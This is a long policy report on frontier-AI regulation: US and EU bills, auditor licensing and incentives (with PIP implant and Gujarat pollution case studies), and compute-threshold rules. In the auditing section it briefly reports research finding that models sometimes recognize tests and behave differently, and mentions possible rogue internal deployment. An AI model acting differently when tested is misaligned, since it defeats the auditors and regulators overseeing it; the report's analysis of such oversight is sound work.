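To allow for a shortage of IVOs, the bill would delay the duty to hire one until at least a year after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client. Since the licensing rules could take 180 days, adequacy assessments might not become compulsory until 18 months or more after enactment. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

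### The power to stop a model

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it if the danger continued. The developer could request a hearing and later challenge the final order in court, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

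The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but it would also limit what the government could do in an emergency that the bill's sponsors had not foreseen.

The bill drew a mixed response from advocates of regulation. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for auditing, transparency and incident reporting related to catastrophic risks, which would probably have blocked the Illinois audits. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized this restriction and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong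 auditing provisions" and the narrowing of its limits on state law since an earlier draft.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, has said he supports a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue.

### The revised bill and its rivals

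Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who led the July bill with Obernolte, released a section-by-section summary of a new version on November 19, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The full text was to follow. The main change is that the new version would not override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. It still relies on IVOs and keeps the government's blocking power. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills before Congress because it has no binding federal safety standards.

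The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. A model would have to meet the government's standards, so a company could not pass simply by following its own framework. The commerce secretary could block a model's release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

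Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, IVOs would do the testing, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the secretary intervened. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a delayed decision would keep a model off the market under the MONITOR Act but not under the FRONTIER Act.

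Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give the government less control over evaluators and models. Evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licensing, more evaluators could start work sooner, but the government would have no license to revoke if an evaluator did poor work.

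| Law or proposal | Who examines the developer or its models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No required auditor | None based on danger |
| Illinois act | Private auditor, for compliance | None based on danger |
| EU code and AI Act | Independent evaluators, who test models | European Commission can require restriction or withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private auditor for compliance; licensed IVO for adequacy at very large developers | Commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
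| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Release requires government approval |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators without a license | Government, after proving imminent catastrophic risk in court |

### The White House accord

The earliest American audit deadline comes from a voluntary accord between the White House and frontier developers. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given the developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before the audit duty begins in Illinois. The accord is a notable change for an administration that, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, had concentrated on winning the AI race and removing regulation it considered burdensome.

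A deadline for hiring an auditor is easier to meet than one for finishing an audit, because the company only has to sign a contract. The accord's value will depend on what the contracts cover. A company could hire a firm to test one model, to check the company's compliance with its own framework or to judge whether that framework is adequate, and in each case it could truthfully say that it had an external safety auditor. The accord is also voluntary, so there is no statutory penalty for breaking it.

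This deadline is only part of the administration's influence over releases. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, developers already face something like licensing, but without the published criteria, time limits and right of appeal that a statute could provide.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

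Fathom, an organization that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers and argues that AI models' abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them. Competing auditors could try different tests and drop those that fail, whereas a single agency might keep a poor test for years because changing it would require new rules. Private organizations can usually hire faster than the government and pay more. They have also done much of the existing work, including METR's reviews. An administration also has less opportunity to use safety tests to punish a company it dislikes if the auditor is outside the government.

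Supporters of government inspectors can point out that inspectors avoid a problem found in private auditing in many industries, where auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. Inspectors with security clearances could compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about what attackers are planning. Inspectors would also work directly for the officials who can stop a release. If they were based inside a company, they could test a model before the company's staff used it, and so before it could start the kind of rogue deployment that METR considered plausible. An IVO would cover internal use too, but the July bill doesn't require it to finish its assessment before that use begins.

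Either system would need the same scarce experts, and employing them in government would not increase their number. To match the staffing of METR's autumn review of Anthropic for four kinds of risk at five companies, a regulator would need about 50 people who can understand unreleased models. The companies they inspect would want to hire most of them.

The government has the greatest advantage over private auditors in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, since a private firm has no public authority to accept a risk for everyone else. Private auditors are stronger mostly in designing and running tests. This favors the MONITOR Act's division of work, as long as the government keeps enough experts to recognize a bad test.

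### Whether audits would entrench large firms

Critics object that audit and licensing rules protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and safety staff that a new competitor can't. The direct cost of an audit only weakly supports this objection. The July FRONTIER Act would count a developer as large only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million, so one audit a year would cost 0.3 percent of that minimum. The bill also reserves adequacy assessments for very large developers, so a smaller competitor would have lighter duties than the market leaders.

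Delay and limited access to auditors could do more damage. A fast-growing company would have only 90 days to hire an auditor after it first qualified as large, and the established companies might already have booked the best ones. The July bill would also require developers to explain how they incorporate widely accepted industry practices, many of which the established companies developed. Approval before release adds a further disadvantage, because a start-up with a single model might have no revenue until the approval came, while a company with several models already on sale can keep earning from them during a two-month wait.

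## Whether auditors find problems and report them

Legislators who require audits expect them to make AI safer. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. The auditor can detect a dangerous problem.
2. The auditor will report it.
3. Someone will act on the report.
4. The developer will behave better because it expects all this.

An audit can correct an existing problem only if the first three premises hold. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, audits would correct only about half of such problems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Deterrence could achieve more, since it also works when no auditor is looking. Few AI audits have taken place, so most of the evidence on these premises comes from other industries.

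### Detecting dangerous behavior

The Illinois act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI doesn't have any yet. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that NetChoice and other technology industry groups argued against the bill by calling the audit requirement premature, because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that, according to the center, industry heavily influenced.

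The center considers the objection weak. It argues that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit only checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. But the wording of those frameworks limits what an auditor can find. The center found that several contain vague commitments, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer that consults nobody has still kept that commitment, so an auditor would have no violation to report.

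Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, which will be difficult because auditors take time to gain experience. They propose tiered accreditation and suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, since a single organization may lack experts in AI testing, computer security and corporate governance.

Auditors often have little time, partly because developers can substantially influence when an outside assessment happens and what it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions fail. Similarly, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives,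 would require a licensed IVO to report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds.

Even a well-designed test can't rule out rare failures. Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the model fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. If users made a million similar requests a day, a rate just below that would mean nearly 3,000 failures.

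This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Research from 2025 and 2026 found that models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently when they do. More tests of the same kind would not solve this, so auditors also need records of how the model behaves with real users.

### The PIP breast implants

An auditor can also miss a problem visible in records it has already examined. According to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell the implants in Europe, PIP needed certificates from a "notified body", a government-designated certifier, and it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it certified the implant's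 design, which specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil.

PIP had been using an unauthorized gel since October 2002. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. A court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

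According to a judgment of the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, TÜV's auditors examined PIP's purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorized gel from its purchasing database, but it hadn't falsified the entries for NuSil gel. Its purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

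TÜV could have found the fraud by comparing the amount of gel with the number of implants, or by asking NuSil how much it had delivered. The appeal court also concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the substitution, because PIP's employees hid the unauthorized gel only when they learned an audit was coming.

TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP systematically concealed the evidence. The French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was itself a victim of the fraud. TÜV also told the Cour de cassation that the comparison was harder than it looked, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many materials and allow for existing stocks and canceled orders. That is a reasonable excuse for overlooking a fall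 in purchases, but a weaker one for overlooking a year without any purchases.

The civil courts took years to decide what TÜV should have done. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) describes a claim by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, that reached the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements.

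French courts then disagreed about whether TÜV had seen such evidence. The appeal court in Versailles cleared it in January 2021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. A month later the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence, which had sided with TÜV in an earlier suit, found it liable. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 whose documents didn't show that they had the certified model, according to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the award at €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

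In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV was at fault but canceled the award. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the audit that should have uncovered it took place in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the case back to an appeal court in Lyon to decide the damages. According to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a ruling in January 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect.

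Like TÜV, a compliance auditor in Illinois will mainly check procedures that the client wrote. It could still make the kind of comparison that TÜV missed, for example between a developer's computing records and its declared training runs.

### What pollution auditors reported in Gujarat

An auditor that finds a problem may keep quiet to avoid losing the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

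Since 1996 the state had required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and sent a report to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the required measurements.

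The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover an average audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
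- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per plant, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Only 56 percent of these readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported that about 85 percent were. They had therefore falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

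The readings for airborne particles strongly suggest that auditors invented numbers. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of the permitted level. The colleges found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. A result just below the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

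Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. This is good evidence that the terms of the job changed auditors' behavior, and that the improvement didn't come just from more honest firms signing up.

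Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but that comparison was not randomized.

### A market with a handful of clients

Auditors report less honestly when the client chooses and pays them, and this is the result most likely to carry over to AI. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few developers to audit. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms shared hundreds of plants, so losing one plant cost a firm little. If there were five frontier developers of equal size, an auditor that lost one would lose a fifth of its possible market.

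A small audit market may also have an advantage, because an auditor with a few prominent clients has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but say recent American experience suggests that even very concentrated audit markets don't produce reliable reports without government oversight.

Assigning auditors at random would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But if only three or four auditors were qualified, the developer would soon get to know them all and could offer them other work. An auditor would also need months to understand a developer's systems, so yearly reassignment would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for this reason.

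The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI. A college could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. A second auditor of an AI developer can repeat a biology test, but has no instrument for checking a judgment that catastrophic risk is low. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder still, because nobody knows the true level of risk.

METR avoided the fee problem in its autumn review of Anthropic by taking no payment. It still depended on Anthropic for access, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism. METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic anyway, so an assessor can resist this pressure, but a legal right of access would reduce it.

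### Whether anyone acts, and whether companies behave better

Gujarat's regulator had largely stopped using the audit reports because it believed they were false, and it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them, and lost. The regulator did act on its own inspections, and in the year before the experiment it had the water or electricity cut off at about 10 percent of the plants.

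The threat of such penalties probably explains why more honest reports led to less pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. They tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300.

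However, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the harshest penalties. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10 percent. The plants seem to have responded to the likely penalty more than to the standard itself.

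AI developers may do the same. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government could suspend a model only if a catastrophic risk was imminent. A developer whose audit found a serious but less urgent weakness would be much like a plant slightly over the limit, with a known problem and a modest chance of a severe penalty.

A company that expects an audit may also hide its problems, as PIP's employees did. Gujarat's plants also knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. Unannounced visits make this harder, but companies dislike them. In its July 2026 statement *Medizinprodukte*, the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband warned that the European Commission's proposed reform of medical device rules would largely abolish unannounced production checks. The association's members earn money from these inspections, but the PIP case supports its argument. After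 the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

### Remedies

Legislators can address these weaknesses in several ways. The July FRONTIER Act includes only some of them.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Central payment | The auditor depends on the client for income | No; the developer hires and pays the auditor |
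| Rotation | The auditor grows too close to the client | Not required |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff hope for a job with the client, or have just left one | Not required, though the licensing rules could add them |
| Auditor liability | A careless auditor doesn't pay for the harm | Almost none for licensed IVOs |
| Government re-checks | Nobody tests the auditor's accuracy | Yes, for very large developers |

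The Illinois act requires an independent auditor but leaves the hiring to the developer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights mentions none of these five remedies in its account of the act.

Central payment has the best evidence, although that evidence covers it only as part of the Gujarat package. The FRONTIER Act's ban on tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result would prevent the crudest pressure, but a developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. The bill lets the government charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could have the government collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditor.

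Rotating auditors looks weaker, since Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could move to another plant. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended mandatory rotation for financial auditors during the industry's 2002 reform, but Congress did not adopt it. In AI, frequent rotation would also quickly use up the few qualified auditors.

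Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. This would stop an auditor from reviewing a company in March and joining it in April. But people who have just left a frontier developer often know best where to look for problems, and a long cooling-off period would keep them out of auditing while their knowledge is fresh.

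The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach to liability from the French courts. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the bill and the government's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. A claim like the one against TÜV would almost certainly fail, because the courts faulted TÜV for insufficient vigilance, not deliberate wrongdoing. A hospital that lost money in an AI cyberattack could not sue the IVO even for deliberate misconduct, since the exception covers only death and serious injury.

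The argument for immunity is that one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, so few organizations would do the work without protection. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practices, but want to avoid a gap in liability. Congress could cap damages for negligence, which would keep auditing affordable and still give auditors a reason to be careful.

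The bill relies instead on the threat of revoking an IVO's license. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but it did little to deter auditors while nobody was checking their readings. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the nonprofit body that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002. The FRONTIER Act would give part of that role to the under secretary for AI security, who could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This is the closest the bill comes to Gujarat's repeat checks, but it doesn't require a different IVO to do the new assessment, so an auditor could check its own work.

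## How training-compute thresholds and reporting work

The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act require audits only of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each developer calculates its own training compute. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue that training compute suits this purpose partly because it is objective and others can verify it after training. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding what to include and checking the result from outside are harder.

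### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the model first makes a prediction (a forward pass). The computer then works backward through the network to find how each parameter, or weight, should change (a backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. The total is therefore

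C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

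6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train Llama 3.1-405B. This is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but less than half the American threshold of 10²⁶.

Other models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. P then counts only the active parameters, as *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, explains in its calculation for the EU rules. With one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is

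6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the model is over both thresholds. It might have several trillion parameters in all, so a developer that used the total would greatly overstate its compute.

A developer can also start from its chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilization is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An Nvidia H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format, so a training run using 50,000 H100s for 70 days at 40 percent utilization also comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

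An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally. A developer that trained in 8-bit but calculated its compute using the 16-bit peak speed would report about half the true figure.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Clark used this method to estimate the cost of reaching each threshold at 2024 prices. Clark assumed 8-bit training on H100s at $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, or roughly $104 million after adding 50 percent for bugs and failed runs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost a tenth as much. A 10²⁶ run should be cheaper now, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, two years would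 cut $104 million to about $47 million. A fixed compute threshold therefore gradually covers less wealthy companies.

The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵ without exceeding the permitted error. The error hardly matters for models far from the threshold. The larger model in *Thomson* took an estimated 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and would have taken only 7.1 × 10²³ even if every chip had run at full speed.

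### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Developers do much of their work on a model after the main training run, so its total training compute depends on how much of that work they count. The European Commission wants them to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, even data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

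Developers may leave out:

- tests of the model, including red-teaming;
- failed experiments that only teach the staff something;
- generating synthetic data that is publicly available;
- training a separate model that scores answers;
- training a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one (distillation).

The exception for distillation could be large. A developer might use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent model and far less to train a smaller model that learns from it. The smaller model's total would not include the compute used to train the parent.

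In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The formula 6 × P × D underestimates the compute used because it leaves out generating the attempts. Generating a token takes one forward pass, which is about 2 × P operations. If the model writes ten answers for each one the developer trains on, generation takes 20 × P operations per training token and training takes 6 × P, for a total of 26 × P. With one trillion active parameters and one trillion training tokens, that comes to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding this to a main training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put a model over the American threshold.

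The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, as well as for the original training run. California's SB 53 has nearly the same wording. Neither provides a list as detailed as the Commission's, so a developer may have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under EU and California rules.

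Under the EU rules, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses much less. In *Thomson*, an earlier stage of training to change the models' values took 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the larger model, about a tenth of 1 percent of its total training compute.

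The FRONTIER Act is less clear about fine-tuning. If its compute count includes the original training run, a start-up could become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A narrower reading would count only the compute that the start-up used itself. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

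### The European thresholds

The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a guide to which models are general-purpose. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that only transcribes speech is exempt even at 10²⁴ FLOP because its abilities are too narrow.

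The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to providers of open-weight models.

The provider should estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep track of its compute throughout the model's life. Later training by the same company counts toward the same model, so a model could cross the threshold months after release.

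A provider can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as test scores. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't exempt a model because it has good safeguards, since someone must still manage its risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

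The European code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

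### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, set the first compute thresholds to take effect anywhere. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to tell the federal government about models above these thresholds, share the results of their safety tests, and describe how they were protecting the models' weights.

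The order also covered computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold as a speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, or 29 days at 40 percent utilization. The government could therefore learn which sites could train a covered model before anyone trained one.

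President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The states then adopted the 10²⁶ threshold but not the lower one for biological models. The order would have covered a specialized biological model trained with 10²⁴ operations, but SB 53 does not.

### Revenue and spending tests

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act all set their training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and add financial tests so that the heaviest duties fall on large companies.

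| Law or bill | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic tier | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model at the 10²⁶ threshold | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| SB 53, large | Also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
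| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, but with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois act, large | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, basic tier | Any above 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
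| FRONTIER Act, large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Framework, registration, yearly compliance audit and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

The FRONTIER Act's figures are from the July text. They include a company's affiliates, so a developer couldn't avoid a tier by moving its spending to a subsidiary. Under the bill, the totals are also recalculated every month, so a fast-growing company would move to a higher tier soon after passing the limits.

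Revenue alone is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up that spends $2 billion on AI and earns $60 million over three years would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. If it sold nothing, it would count as large under neither, because the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both a spending test and a revenue test. It could then train a very capable model and use it internally without being required to have a safety framework or an audit. Revenue tests are meant to spare small companies paperwork they could not afford, but a company that can spend $2 billion on AI can afford it. Using the spending test alone would close this gap.

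Both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Act let officials change the threshold without new legislation. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary for AI security would review the figures at least every two years but could only raise them, so Congress would have to lower them if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

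### Notice, audits and permission

Governments use thresholds to learn about a model, to choose which developers need an audit, and to require permission. A badly chosen threshold has very different consequences for each purpose.

A notification threshold can be set low because including a harmless model has limited consequences. In Europe, the provider of a harmless model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must send the Commission an estimate and can argue for an exemption. This takes some staff time, though the provider must also meet the safety duties until the Commission agrees.

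An audit threshold has to be more selective because qualified auditors are scarce. That scarcity is the best reason for the FRONTIER Act's financial tests, which limit the most demanding assessments to a few companies.

A permission threshold can stop a project altogether. Setting it too low holds up harmless work, and setting it too high exempts dangerous models from approval. The FRONTIER Act's registration rule is in practice a notification rule, even though a large developer couldn't develop, release or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill lists no grounds on which the government could refuse it. Developers that fail to file would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

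Some proposals for international agreements go much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and separates thresholds that would ban training from those that would require licensing or monitoring. Four of the proposals give figures, and two of those would regulate training above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban it above 10²⁷. The strictest would regulate training from 10²² FLOP and ban it from 10²⁴, a tenth of the level at which the EU requires notification. It would also regulate any cluster at least as large as 16 H100 chips, and many universities own clusters of that size.

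### How many models exceed each threshold

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI's published list contained 33 models estimated to have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 22 were probably below the threshold but too close or too poorly documented to rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

These figures are rough because many developers publish neither their parameter counts nor their compute. Epoch labeled only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision. For some of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4 was 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so the model may not have crossed the American threshold.

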